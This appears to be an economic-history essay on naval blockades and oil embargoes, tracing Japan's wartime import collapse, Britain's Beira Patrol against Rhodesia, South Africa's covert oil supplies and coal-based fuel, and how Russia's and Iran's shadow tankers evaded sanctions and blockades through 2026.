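By November 1944 Japan had too little material left to reallocate, and total war production began to fall. Bauxite imports had dropped from 136,000 tons in the second quarter to 30,000 in the third, with only 3,000 tons in stock. In the first half of 1945 Japan imported 2.7 million tons of the 16 bulk goods, an annual rate 73% below that of 1941. The last part of the reduction in imports caused most of the damage, as in the earlier arithmetic on substitution.

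### What Japan tried

Japan's largest effort went into building ships. Deliveries of merchant vessels rose from 210,000 tons in 1941 to 1.6 million tons of steel ships in 1944. To save time, builders left out double bottoms and many internal walls, so a torpedo hit was more likely to sink the ship. Engines broke down constantly. Four yards mass-produced a small ship of 830 tons, which was a poorer target for submarines but needed more fuel and crew per ton of cargo. Warships and merchant ships together took 35% of Japan's steel, and the steelworks needed ore and coal that came by sea.

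Officials also shortened shipping routes by replacing distant iron ore with ore from Korea and China and moving cargo by rail as far as possible. But American aircraft attacked the ore traffic on the Yangtze, and Japan's railways could not carry all the coal that had once gone by ship. Japan's own ore and coal were scarce and of poor quality. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that they could support at most 1.5 million tons of steel a year, compared with the 7.8 million tons Japan produced in 1943.

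Fuel substitutes were even worse. Japan had planned a synthetic oil industry like Germany's, but it produced little. Factories made alcohol from rice, sweet potatoes and sugar that people could have eaten. By 1945 workers had built some 40,000 small stills to extract oil from pine roots, but the process was slow and could not replace imported crude. The air forces lowered the octane of their fuel from 92 to 87 and cut basic flying training from 100 hours to as little as 30. Suicide attacks became attractive partly because they needed less skill and no fuel for the return trip.

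Food rationing could save little because even before the war the Japanese ate only about 2,000 calories a day per person, compared with 3,400 in the United States. Farmers now lacked imported fertiliser, and the fishing catch fell by more than half as the navy took boats and fuel ran short. In April 1945 the government decided to use nearly all its remaining shipping for food and salt. This was probably the right choice for the population, but it ended most imports for the steelworks. By this point Japan had few of Olson's low-value uses left to cut.

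### How much did the blockade do by itself?

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that even without air attacks on cities or factories, the loss of imports would have left war production 40% to 50% below its 1944 peak by August 1945. Nobody could observe that outcome, because B-29s had burned large parts of 66 cities by then. But investigators compared factories in 39 cities and found that by July, bomb-damaged factories were producing 27% of their peak output and undamaged ones 54%.

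A fall of 46% in undamaged factories fits the estimate well. This evidence is imperfect, because raids also kept workers at home and interrupted deliveries to these factories, but the factories may also have gained workers and materials from the ruined ones. Much of the bombing was redundant. Most of the oil refineries it destroyed had no oil, and the aluminium industry had run out of bauxite.

The Survey thought the bombers would have been better used against Japan's railways. Such attacks had done much to stop the German economy. It calculated that 650 B-29 sorties could have cut Honshu's main lines and the rail tunnels to Kyushu, while carrier aircraft could have sunk the train ferries from Hokkaido. Carrier aircraft attacked the ferries in July, but the wider railway campaign had barely begun when Japan surrendered.

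### Could blockade have forced a surrender?

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki on 9 August, the day the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered "certainly prior to 31 December 1945", and probably before 1 November, even without the bombs, Soviet entry or any planned invasion.

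The Survey's conclusion assumed that conventional bombing would also continue, so it is not a judgement on the blockade alone, although people often cite it that way. Its evidence came largely from Japan's surviving leaders. In May the six-member council that directed the war had begun to discuss ending it, and Japan had asked the Soviet Union to mediate. On 20 June the Emperor told the council that he wanted a plan to end the war at once. He also intended to send Prince Konoye to Moscow with private instructions to obtain peace on any terms. Konoye later said that the sinking and mining of ships had been as effective as the B-29 raids on industry.

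The council's behaviour in August makes the Survey's dates doubtful. Three members would accept unconditional surrender, while the army minister and the two chiefs of staff wanted to fight on unless the Allies granted conditions. This split continued after both atomic bombs and the Soviet attack. The Emperor broke the deadlock only after the prime minister used the fear of more atomic bombs to bring him into the discussion. Since the bombs and the Soviet attack did not change the three military men's position, another few months of hunger might not have changed it either.

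The blockade had also weakened the army's plan less than it had weakened the economy. Japan still had about 2 million soldiers and over 9,000 aircraft at home to fight an invasion, and 97% of its stored weapons and ammunition were safe in underground or scattered depots. The army could have fought without more imports, at least for a while. Without the new shocks, the Emperor might still have intervened later in the year, since he already wanted peace. But the Survey's own transport specialists admitted it was "a matter of conjecture" whether attacks on transport could have forced a surrender as effectively as the methods actually used. By Pape's standard, Japan can't count as a case of coercion by blockade, because its surrender has other credible explanations.

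Ending the war by blockade would also have killed more civilians. By summer 1945, average consumption had fallen to about 1,680 calories a day, and beriberi (a vitamin-deficiency disease) and tuberculosis had become much more common. Air attacks had killed about 330,000 civilians, including some 100,000 in the two atomic bombings. If the Allies had relied on blockade and conventional bombing until November or December, the raids would have continued, and the Japanese would have had less imported food, less fertiliser and fewer ships to move the harvest to the cities that autumn.

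## Why did oil embargoes fail to stop fuel reaching Rhodesia and South Africa?

By 1945 American forces could attack ships on every sea route to Japan, and Japan's oil imports had stopped. Twenty years later Britain tried to cut off oil to its landlocked colony of Southern Rhodesia, but closed only one of the three main routes.

Rhodesia's white minority, led by Ian Smith, declared independence from Britain on 11 November 1965 to avoid rule by the black majority. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, had ruled out using force. The United Nations Security Council called on all members to stop supplying Rhodesia with oil, and Britain imposed its own ban on 17 December. *The Beira Patrol* (Mobley, 2002) describes how oil could reach Rhodesia. A pipeline carried crude oil from Beira, a port in the Portuguese colony of Mozambique, to Rhodesia's only refinery at Umtali. Trains could bring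 fuel through Mozambique, mainly from the port of Lourenço Marques (now Maputo), and lorries could bring it from South Africa.

British intelligence warned in October 1965 that even a full trade embargo would not by itself cripple Rhodesia, but Wilson predicted in January 1966 that sanctions might end the rebellion "within a matter of weeks rather than months". Rhodesia's refinery had already closed for lack of crude, but by February newspapers were reporting tanker lorries crossing from South Africa.

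### Nine years off Beira

The Royal Navy began patrolling off Beira in March 1966, after reports that tankers were bringing crude for Rhodesia. At first it could turn a ship back only with permission from the ship's home country. Greece refused permission for the tanker *Joanna V*, so on 5 April a British frigate could only escort it into Beira. Four days later the Security Council authorised Britain to use force.

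The patrol closed the Beira route. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1978), the foreign secretary, David Owen, said that no oil had entered Rhodesia through Beira since December 1965. But in September 1966 a British minister reported that 220,000 gallons a day were reaching the country by other routes, while it needed only 200,000 under strict rationing. That ration comes to roughly 260,000 tons a year. Wilson (1978), in *1978 Speech on Rhodesia*, put the country's needs at 400,000 tons, so rationing had apparently cut demand by about a third, and smuggling more than covered the rest.

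In five years the patrol intercepted 47 tankers bound for Beira and let 42 of them proceed. It may have found few suspects partly because it deterred smugglers. But smugglers also had little reason to try Beira when they could use Lourenço Marques, where the Portuguese counted 169 tankers arriving between April 1966 and May 1967, 58 of them flying the British flag. Many of those tankers carried fuel for legitimate customers.

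The patrol lasted until Mozambique became independent in June 1975. It used 76 warships and supply ships and, by one estimate, cost £100 million to operate. If Rhodesia used 400,000 tons of oil a year, the patrol cost about £27 for each ton, several times the price of crude in the 1960s. The extra cost to Britain was lower than this, because some of the ships would have been at sea anyway.

The Ministry of Defence repeatedly asked to end the patrol. The Foreign Office refused because Britain had drafted the resolution, and ending the patrol would have looked like accepting Smith's government. Britain had also written the resolution so that only its own navy could use force, partly to avoid offers of help from the Soviet Union.

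### Why Britain left the other routes open

British planners worked out what a wider blockade would take. The table uses estimates that Mobley found in government files from 1966 to 1969.

| Ports blockaded | Ships needed | Routes left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beira | 6 frigates, to keep 2 on patrol | Lourenço Marques and South Africa |
| Beira and Lourenço Marques | 15 frigates and 4 or 5 supply ships | South Africa |
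| All ports in Mozambique and South Africa | 7 carriers and at least 60 frigates | None by sea |

Closing Lourenço Marques as well would have cost £1.5 million a month and forced the navy to give up most of its other overseas commitments. Even then, South Africa could have supplied Rhodesia, whose needs were only 8% of the 5 million tons of oil South Africa used each year.

Ministers also considered limiting oil shipments to Lourenço Marques to what its normal customers needed, much as the Allies had limited the imports of neutral countries in the First World War. That port also served Botswana, Swaziland and the Transvaal, South Africa's industrial heartland. But even if Britain had held South Africa to its usual 5 million tons, South Africans could have kept Rhodesia fully supplied by using 8% less themselves. The First World War rations worked better partly because the United States eventually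 helped enforce them. In the 1960s neither France nor the United States was willing to pressure its oil companies, and South Africa openly rejected sanctions.

Britain could have threatened South Africa's own trade, but successive governments refused to do so without other Western countries. Britain had large investments in South Africa to protect, and in 1967 an economic crisis forced it to devalue the pound. The Lord Chancellor said in Hansard's *Southern Rhodesia Act 1965 Continuation* (1978) that confrontation would have done Britain irreparable economic harm.

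### What the Bingham inquiry found

While the Royal Navy patrolled off Beira to stop oil reaching Rhodesia, British oil companies were helping to supply it. David Owen, the foreign secretary, set up an inquiry in 1977 under Thomas Bingham, a barrister, who published his findings the following year.

Wilson's government had mainly blamed the French company CFP, which sold oil as Total. In October 1967 ministers were still studying ways to put pressure on it, according to a committee minute from the Cabinet Office (1967). Early in 1968 they learned that fuel from Shell and BP was also reaching Rhodesia through Lourenço Marques. The South African company Freight Services was selling it on.

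The companies responded with a swap in which Total supplied the fuel for Rhodesia, and Shell and BP gave Total fuel in South Africa in return. This took Shell Mozambique, which was registered in Britain and subject to British law, out of the supply chain, but Rhodesia received as much fuel as before. According to Mount's *Scapegoat and spivmaster* (1978), Shell's Frank McFadzean thought the arrangement "pretty thin" but acceptable if it was "legally sound".

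The swap ended in 1971, and Shell Mozambique went back to supplying the trade directly. The companies' London offices found out in 1974 but did not tell the government. In 1976 South Africa's state oil company took over the sales to Rhodesia's agents. To compensate the British companies' subsidiaries, it gave them extra customers in South Africa, based on how much each had previously sold to Rhodesia. This arrangement was still in place when Bingham finished his report.

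American companies took part too. A campaign pamphlet in the AAM Archives describes how Mobil's South African subsidiary used a chain of intermediaries, which it called a "paper-chase". In 1970 Esso offered to supply the whole Rhodesian market at a heavy discount. The buyers turned it down, probably because they felt safer with several suppliers. Sellers were competing for Rhodesia's business, although an embargoed country would normally expect to pay extra for fuel.

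Ministers disagreed about who had known. George Thomson, who met the oil companies in February 1968 and February 1969, said that officials had sent full records to the ministers most concerned. He also said that a cabinet committee chaired by Wilson had heard in 1968 that British oil was reaching Rhodesia. Wilson said he did not learn of the traffic that Bingham exposed until April 1978. The minute describing the swap had reached his office in 1969, but nobody had marked it for his attention. He admitted seeing a letter in March 1968 that said some of Rhodesia's oil came from British companies' deliveries, but said he had taken this to mean that unreliable dealers were reselling it. He therefore knew that British oil was getting through, though he may not have known about the swap.

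Bingham put much of the blame on Louis Walker, who managed Shell and BP's joint business in southern Africa, for not telling London enough. Mount calls him a scapegoat. South African law barred Walker from disclosing information about oil supplies or imposing conditions on buyers, and he had told British officials in 1966 that a lot of oil was going through. Mount's defence is persuasive for the early years but weaker for 1971, when Walker did not report that the swap had ended. The prime minister, James Callaghan, promised a further inquiry in a statement reproduced by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, but the Foundation's list of files from 1979 shows that the next government decided against one.

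### A higher price is not a shortage

The embargo made Rhodesia's fuel more expensive. In Hansard (1967), the defence secretary, Denis Healey, called the patrol "wholly effective" because it had cut off the most direct route for Rhodesia's oil. He added that importing refined fuel over long distances was draining the country's foreign currency. This hurt Rhodesia, but much less than running out of fuel would have.

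Suppose a country spends 4% of its income on fuel, and evading an embargo raises the price by half. If it buys the same amount as before, it loses about 2% of its income. If it loses 90% of its fuel and can barely substitute anything else, the production function used earlier gives a loss of 86% of output. Closing the cheapest route causes something like the 2% loss as long as another route can carry the whole supply.

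Owen thought sanctions had steadily weakened Rhodesia's economy, but their failure to bring majority rule had encouraged black Rhodesians to take up arms. Majority rule came in 1980, after years of guerrilla war. William Minter and Elizabeth Schmidt argued in a 1988 article, *When Sanctions Worked*, that sanctions deserve more credit than they usually get. Sanctions probably made the war harder to pay for, but Smith's army kept getting fuel throughout, so the oil embargo did not deny it the means to fight.

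### How South Africa bought oil in secret

South Africa was itself under an oil embargo by then. Arab producers had stopped official sales in 1973, but Iran kept selling and came to supply most of South Africa's crude. Iran joined the embargo after its revolution in 1979. The Security Council never made an oil embargo on South Africa compulsory, so companies and shipowners in most countries could still take part in the trade.

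Middlemen arranged oil supplies despite the embargoes. Koch (1995), in *How Chiavelli earned his tax free millions*, reports that the broker Marino Chiavelli earned $7.5 million a month for arranging one secret deal in 1980. If that deal had supplied 100,000 barrels a day (an illustrative figure), his fee would have added $2.50 a barrel, when oil cost more than $30.

Tankers often hid where they were going, and the South African government arranged for them to unload quickly off Durban, which left less time to identify them. Some shipping firms were open about the trade. After the *Albahaa B* exploded in 1980, the head of the firm that managed it said it had just made "a normal scheduled run" from the Middle East to Durban, according to the press report *Tanker ‘broke S.A. oil ban’* (Papers Past). Another tanker, the *Salem*, arrived off Durban under the name *Lema* and secretly delivered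 oil that belonged to Shell. It then took back its real name, and its crew sank it off Senegal to hide the theft. *The oil embargo, the apartheid state and piracy on the high seas* argues that South Africa's need for secret suppliers exposed it to this kind of fraud.

Anti-apartheid campaigners in the Netherlands set up the Shipping Research Bureau in 1979 to trace these voyages. *Putting Money over Mouth, Profit over Principle*, a chapter in the bureau's 1995 book, covers Arab and Iranian sales to South Africa from 1973 to 1993, so the sales continued long after those producers had announced that they would stop. According to a passage from South Africa's Truth Commission carried by SABC News, the country depended on Shell, BP, Mobil, Caltex and Total to break the ban. All but Caltex also appear in the accounts of Rhodesia's supply above.

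### Stockpiles and petrol from coal

South Africa also prepared for a complete cutoff. It stored crude oil in disused coal mines, and its state-backed company Sasol made fuel from coal. Sasol used the Fischer-Tropsch process, whereas Germany had made most of its synthetic fuel by hydrogenation.

The process starts in a gasifier, where coal reacts with steam and oxygen under pressure. Burning part of the coal supplies the heat, and the rest becomes mostly carbon monoxide and hydrogen. The plant then removes tar, sulphur and carbon dioxide, because sulphur would ruin the catalyst in the next stage. Some of the carbon monoxide also reacts with steam to produce more hydrogen:

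$$\mathrm{CO+H_2O\rightarrow CO_2+H_2}$$

The cleaned gas passes over an iron catalyst, where carbon monoxide and hydrogen combine into chains of carbon and hydrogen. Sasol's newer plants ran this stage at about 350°C, much hotter than the German process. The higher temperature gives shorter chains and more petrol. Finally, a refinery separates the products, joins the smallest molecules together and breaks up the largest to make petrol and diesel.

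In 1978 South Africa made about 4% of the oil it used from coal. Owen expected the share to reach one-sixth within a few years. Two large plants at Secunda, which started up in 1980 and 1982 and cost nearly R6 billion, raised it further. They could eventually make about 150,000 barrels a day, probably around a third of the country's fuel.

This fuel was expensive, and by the end of the 1980s the government was guaranteeing Sasol a price equivalent to about $23 a barrel of crude. With oil at $17, the subsidy on 150,000 barrels a day would have been about $330 million a year.

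Owen told parliament that even a total embargo would take years to have its full effect, because South Africa had coal, large stocks and ways to save fuel. For example, stocks equal to two years' normal use would last three years if coal supplied one-sixth of the country's needs and drivers and factories saved another sixth.

### What evasion cost

President P. W. Botha gave the best-known figure for the extra cost in 1986, when he said South Africa had paid R22 billion more for oil between 1973 and 1984 than it normally would have. That was about R1.8 billion a year, or roughly 3% of national output over the period. Adding the cost of building the Secunda fuel plants brings the total to nearly R28 billion, but this may count some spending twice, and the plants went on producing fuel for decades.

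Botha also said that South Africa at times had only a week's oil left. This is hard to reconcile with the large reserves that Owen described in 1978, unless Botha was leaving out the strategic stockpile. He was also defending the spending, so he had a reason to make the danger sound acute. But he was clear that South Africa had chosen to spend the money rather than let its transport stop.

### What ended apartheid?

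The cost of oil was probably not the main reason the government gave way. The extra cost was probably highest around 1980, when Iran had just stopped selling and world prices were near their peak. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, well before President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress, the main liberation movement, in February 1990 and began to negotiate an end to white rule.

The refusal of loans came closer to cutting South Africa off than the oil embargo did. In the summer of 1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. South Africa had to suspend repayments on about $14 billion of debt. It could get oil from other sellers at higher prices, but it could not find new lenders on anything like the old scale. For the rest of the decade it had to export more than it imported to repay its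 creditors, which held back growth.

The banks were reacting to a revolt in the black townships that began in 1984 and made South Africa look like a bad risk. Some of the damage usually attributed to sanctions therefore came from internal resistance.

Philip Levy, an economist, argued in *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999) that sanctions played only a small part in ending apartheid. He gave more weight to black opposition, the inefficiency of the apartheid economy and the fall of the Soviet bloc. The fall of the Soviet bloc helps to explain the timing, because de Klerk acted less than three months after the Berlin Wall opened, when white South Africans had less reason to fear that a black government would bring in Soviet influence. In *How Sanctions Work* (1999), the political scientists Neta Crawford and Audie Klotz give sanctions more credit, arguing that they also worked by isolating white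 South Africans and encouraging the government's opponents, effects that a tally of economic losses would miss.

Levy's account fits the oil embargo well, since South Africa paid the extra cost for years without conceding majority rule, but it fits the loan refusals less well. The revolt probably did most to convince white leaders that they could not keep governing as before, but the shortage of foreign credit made it much harder for them to delay change.

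## How do Iran, Venezuela and Russia keep selling oil under sanctions?

South Africa had no oil of its own, so it bought oil in secret. Iran, Venezuela and Russia use similar methods to sell theirs. Sanctions on these three countries aim to deny them income rather than an input such as fuel. Income is easier to replace than fuel because one buyer's dollar is worth as much as another's, so an exporter that loses its old customers only has to find new ones.

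### Why the price cap kept Russian oil on the market

Stopping some of a large exporter's sales raises the price of the oil it still sells. The effect on its revenue is roughly:

$$\frac{\text{new revenue}}{\text{old revenue}}\approx(1-c)\left(1+\frac{s\,c}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here c is the fraction of the country's sales that sanctions stop, and s is the country's share of world supply. Epsilon (ε) measures how readily the rest of the market adjusts. When the price rises by 1%, buyers use less and other producers pump more, which together make up for a loss of ε% of world supply.

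Suppose an exporter supplies 5% of the world's oil, sanctions stop 20% of its sales, and ε is 0.1 (an illustrative value). World supply falls by 1%, so the price rises by 10%. The exporter's revenue falls by 12% instead of 20%, and everyone else pays 10% more for oil.

In December 2022 the G7 group of rich countries and their allies introduced a price cap to avoid this. Their companies could ship, insure or finance Russian oil for buyers elsewhere only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. If the market price was $80, Russia would sell the same amount of oil for 25% less, and the world price would not have to rise.

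The cap relied on Western control of shipping insurance. Most large tankers had liability cover from the International Group of P&I Clubs, associations of shipowners based in Western countries, and there were very few alternatives, according to the Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026). The EU later lowered its own cap, but the United States did not follow. The EU cap stood at $44 a barrel in July 2026, according to Verhelst's *EU pushes to extend price cap on Russian oil by 6 months* (2026).

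Russia responded by finding ships that didn't need Western services. Iran and Venezuela had used such ships for years. These tankers, now called the shadow fleet, carry sanctioned oil with hidden owners, doubtful insurance or false identities. Before the cap, the fleet had about 200 ships.

### How a cargo reaches its buyer

The process usually starts when a shell company, which exists mainly on paper and hides the real owner, buys an old tanker. In October 2026, 93% of the shadow tankers carrying Russian oil were more than 15 years old, according to the Kyiv School of Economics' monthly *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026). The owner then needs a flag, meaning a country that registers the ship and whose law applies on board. Some owners choose a country that makes few checks, and others claim a flag without registering.

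The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) follows one ship through several of these steps. In May 2026 the *Midas* belonged to a Marshall Islands company and flew Panama's flag. It spent nearly 23 hours at Kozmino, a Russian oil terminal on the Pacific, where its reported depth in the water increased from 6 metres to 14.7, a sign that it had taken on cargo. On 19 May the United States imposed sanctions on it for carrying Iranian oil. In July it was renamed the *Midag* and began falsely claiming Zimbabwe's flag. Its registered owner is now a Liberian company, and it has no known liability insurer. It waited off Sri Lanka for three months and then sailed through the Suez Canal. EU forces boarded it in the Mediterranean on 13 November, confirmed that the flag was false and let it go.

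Crews also hide voyages. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, but a crew can switch the transmitter off before entering port or send a false position. Crews can transfer oil from one ship to another at sea, and the seller can then use papers that name a different country of origin. Hindustan Times' *The U.S. is hunting the shadow fleet* reports that these transfers doubled in the year to February 2026.

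Most Russian oil is exported without a ship-to-ship transfer. In September 2026, 11.6 million of the 142.7 million barrels that Russia shipped, or 8%, went through at least one, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026). Some of those transfers had an ordinary purpose. Russian terminals cannot load the largest class of tanker, so smaller ships fill those tankers at sea.

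Refining can hide the origin of oil more thoroughly. In October, refineries in India, Turkey and Brunei that use Russian crude sold €1.6 billion of oil products to countries that sanction Russia. The EU bans products made from Russian crude, yet 12 shipments from such refineries reached its ports that month.

Buyers of sanctioned oil normally expect a discount for the risk and trouble, but its size depends on how badly they need the oil. Urals, Russia's main export grade, averaged $101.70 a barrel in October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *India Becomes Second-Largest Buyer Of Russian Fossil Fuels In October*. Brent, the international benchmark, closed at $105.80 on 15 October. A monthly average and a single day's price are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests a discount of only a few dollars.

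### Why nobody agrees on the size of the fleet

Estimates of the shadow fleet range from about 600 ships to 1,500, partly because it has no official definition. The Maritime Executive's *Sanctions Drive Growth of a Parallel Shipping Economy* puts the worldwide fleet at 1,000 to 1,500 tankers. Ukraine's government register listed 1,404 vessels in Russia's fleet alone in May 2026 (The Kyiv Independent, *EU naval operation boards Arabian Sea Russian shadow fleet ship*, 2026). The EU's sanctions list is about half as long (UNN, *France and Britain are gathering allies in Paris*, 2026). The table shows how much the total depends on what each count includes.

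| What the count includes | Ships | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow tankers used for Russian oil in October 2026 | 184 | KSE Institute |
| Ships on the EU's sanctions list in late 2026 | over 670 | UNN |
| Shadow oil tankers worldwide in August 2025 | 1,140 | Atlantic Council |
| Ukraine's register of Russia's fleet, May 2026 | 1,404 | The Kyiv Independent |
| Tankers active in the "opaque market" at any time from January 2021 to November 2023 | over 1,600 | Atlantic Council |

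A one-month count misses ships that are returning or waiting for work. If every tanker took two to three months to deliver its oil and return, 184 in a month would mean a working fleet of roughly 370 to 550. The true number is probably lower, because ships sailing from Russia's Pacific ports to China return much sooner. Long-term registers can overstate the fleet by including ships that have stopped carrying Russian oil. Worldwide figures also include ships that serve Iran and Venezuela, although some tankers carry oil for all three countries.

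### What the fleet carries and earns

Russia exported about 5.4 million barrels of oil a day by sea in October, and KSE Institute attributes two-thirds of this, or 3.6 million barrels a day, to shadow tankers. *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026), written for the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), gives a similar share of 63%. Analysts estimated about 80% for 2025, but they may have used a broader definition. Worldwide, shadow tankers carried 6% to 7% of crude oil in 2025.

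According to Wickenden, tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries carried the other 37% of Russia's seaborne oil. They probably could not have carried much crude legally, since Urals was selling for more than twice the EU's price cap. CREA wants insurers to check bank statements, which suggests it does not trust the prices traders declare.

Russia earned $102 billion from crude exports between January and September 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, according to a European Commission report described in The Kyiv Independent's *EU report confirms Trump threw Russian energy sector an economic lifeline* (2026). Iran earned $48 billion from crude and condensate, a very light oil, in 2025, but its trade then faced a much more forceful kind of enforcement.

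### From listing ships to boarding them

Western governments at first mainly put individual tankers on sanctions lists, which barred them from ports and services but often failed to stop them. The *Soufia 1* has carried more than 12 million barrels of Iranian, Russian and Venezuelan oil in recent years, according to PortNews' *EU expands Russian shadow fleet crackdown with first Indian Ocean tanker boarding* (2026). The EU listed it in December 2024, the United States in January 2025 and Britain that May, but it was still at sea in December 2026.

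In December 2024, twelve European countries agreed to ask suspected shadow tankers for proof of insurance. Britain had questioned more than 600 ships by January 2026. Finland went further and boarded the *Eagle S* in the Baltic after the ship damaged undersea cables. The United States began seizing tankers carrying Venezuelan oil and pursued some ships as far as the Indian Ocean. By February 2026, what Hindustan Times calls a "quasi blockade" had largely cut China and Cuba off from Venezuelan oil.

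On 14 June, British marines boarded the tanker *Smyrtos* in the English Channel. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a merchant ship on the high seas if it has good reason to suspect that the ship has no nationality. The *Smyrtos* had claimed the flag of Cameroon, but British officials concluded that it had no valid flag.

*UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the ship was still anchored off southern England more than five months later, with over 113,000 tonnes of oil on board. That is about 825,000 barrels, or less than four hours of Russia's seaborne exports. After each seizure, a government must also decide who pays for the ship and what happens to its cargo and crew. European forces have therefore let many ships go after checking their papers. They released the *Soufia 1* after such a check in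 December, although it had no flag.

France boarded six suspected shadow tankers in the year before a conference in Paris on 4 December 2026, according to La Nación's *European leaders meet in Paris to take aim at Russia's shadow fleet*. At the conference, forty countries agreed to extend sanctions to maritime services and ships' captains, according to Noovo Info's *Les Européens «déterminés» à renforcer la lutte contre la «flotte fantôme» russe* (2026). The European Commission had already proposed adding more than 70 ships to the EU's sanctions list and banning all tankers insured in Russia.

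### How Russia protected its tankers

Using a false flag became risky once European navies started boarding ships that did so. In October 2025, 20 tankers under the Russian flag delivered 6% of the Russian oil carried by the shadow fleet. A year later, 62 delivered 47%. Over the same period, the number of shadow tankers with false flags fell from 112 to 40. Other owners moved their ships from one small registry to another. Of the 41 tankers that carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea after December 2025, 20 had switched from the flag of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 had already changed to another flag, mostly Russia's.

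A genuine Russian flag removes the main legal ground for boarding a ship but makes the ship much easier to identify, so Russia has in effect traded some concealment for state protection. Nearly nine in ten of the ships that changed to the Russian flag were already under Western sanctions. The Russian navy now escorts some tankers through the Baltic and the English Channel. On 19 and 20 September, 11 tankers with a combined capacity of about 10 million barrels passed through the Channel towards Asia, according to *Russian Flag as a Shield* (2026) by the Robert Lansing Institute, a small think tank.

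European officials quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Spain resumes Russian LNG purchases ahead of key deadline, new report reveals* (2026) want to keep making Russia's exports more expensive, though they do not expect to stop every ship. They count the naval escorts as one of the costs they have imposed. Their aim is reasonable, but much more modest than cutting off Russia's oil income.

### The blockade of Iran

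The United States went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026 and began a naval blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April. Some tankers evaded it that spring. The United States lifted the blockade after the two governments reached an understanding in June, then restored it on 14 July after the understanding collapsed.

The second blockade almost completely stopped Iran's crude exports. The data firm Kpler recorded none in September, for the first time since it began tracking them in 2013, according to World Israel News' *Iran exports $1 billion in petroleum products despite US naval blockade* (2026). An American advocacy group that watches Iranian shipping found no evidence that a tanker of Iranian crude had got through since 12 July. But Kpler recorded more than 180 shipments of fuels and petrochemicals during the blockade, worth about $1 billion in total.

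The American military estimates that it has stopped over $33 billion of oil exports. Iran earned about $4 billion a month from crude in 2025. At that rate, it would have earned about $28 billion over the almost seven months that the two blockades had lasted in total by early December. Prices were higher in 2026, so the military's figure is plausible, although it makes little allowance for the ships that escaped in spring.

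Iran's income fell later than its exports because buyers were still paying for earlier shipments. A Kpler analyst quoted in Gulf News' *Hormuz showdown?* expected these payments to run out by mid-December, which would cost Iran $3 billion to $6 billion a month. About 43 million barrels were stuck inside the blockade zone. Iran pumped about 1.86 million barrels a day in October, down from 3.4 million before the war.

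Iran kept testing the blockade. On 17 November the tanker *Olym* pumped about 200,000 barrels of crude into a smaller ship, the *Hao Fan*, near Iran's main export terminal at Kharg Island. Both had switched off their transmitters, and the *Hao Fan*, which was not on the American sanctions list, had been sending a false position off Oman. *Iranian Crude Transfer and Expanded U.S. Blockade*, a blog post (thecrudelife, 2026), reports that the United States changed its rules the next day to let its navy stop any ship that received Iranian cargo at sea, even one that had never entered Iranian waters.

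Iran also threatened to widen the conflict. In late November it was reportedly preparing to send 14 tankers through the blockade, perhaps with military escorts. "If we cannot sell oil, others should not be able to sell it either," said Vahid Ahmadi, a member of parliament. Like Japan in 1941, Iran could estimate when it would run out, which gave it a reason to act sooner.

Geography explains much of the difference between Iran and Russia. Iran loads most of its crude at one terminal, in a gulf with one exit to the ocean. Russia's shadow tankers load in the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Pacific. The United States was also willing to use force against ships serving a country it was at war with, while European governments have tried to avoid a naval clash with Russia.

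### The price that enforcers pay

Russia and Iran together produce over 11% of the world's oil, so governments that try to keep this oil off the market risk raising fuel prices for their own voters. After the war with Iran began, traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf, fell sharply and oil became scarce. The United States temporarily waived some sanctions on Russia to limit the price rise. In June it also authorised sales of Iranian oil, a sharp reversal (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Treasury Issues Sweeping Iran Oil Waiver*). That waiver was linked to peace talks, so prices were probably not the only reason for it.

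By October American diesel cost $6.31 a gallon, up from $3.65 a year earlier, according to The National's *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027* (2026). President Donald Trump announced a deal with Russia for 300,000 tonnes of diesel immediately and more later. On 9 October the Treasury authorised imports of Russian diesel until April 2027. A week later Trump waived new sanctions and tariffs on Russia two days before they would have taken effect, according to Legal 500's *OFAC Update* (2026). Wickenden found that no Russian diesel had reached American ports by the end of October, so the concession gave American drivers little direct relief at first.

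The EU recalculates its price cap on Russian oil every six months, and the jump in oil prices could have raised the cap sharply just as Russia was earning more. In July, EU governments froze it at $44 a barrel for a year, according to New Vision's *EU locks in oil price cap in new round of Russia sanctions* (2026). To get agreement on the sanctions package, they let a Greek company keep shipping Russian liquefied gas from the Arctic.

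The war with Iran raised oil prices, which helped Russia pay for its war in Ukraine. CREA estimates that higher prices gave Russia an extra $35.9 billion from seaborne exports in six months, according to Gândul's *Veniturile Rusiei din petrol și gaze au atins cel mai mare nivel* (2026). In one week of October, Russia's crude shipments were worth $2.76 billion, the highest weekly value since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026). The upward pressure on prices had eased somewhat by 20 November, when Brent was trading near $91 a barrel.

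### How much has Russia lost?

The best evidence that sanctions hurt Russia comes from before the Iran war. Russia's crude revenue fell to $6 billion in February 2026, from an average of $8.4 billion a month in 2025. Oil was plentiful, India was buying less Russian crude under American pressure, and traders were struggling to sell about 300 million barrels of Russian and Iranian oil at sea. Revenue almost doubled to $11.3 billion in March and had reached $14.5 billion by September. Buyers can refuse sanctioned oil or demand a large discount when they can easily get oil elsewhere, but they have much less choice in a shortage.

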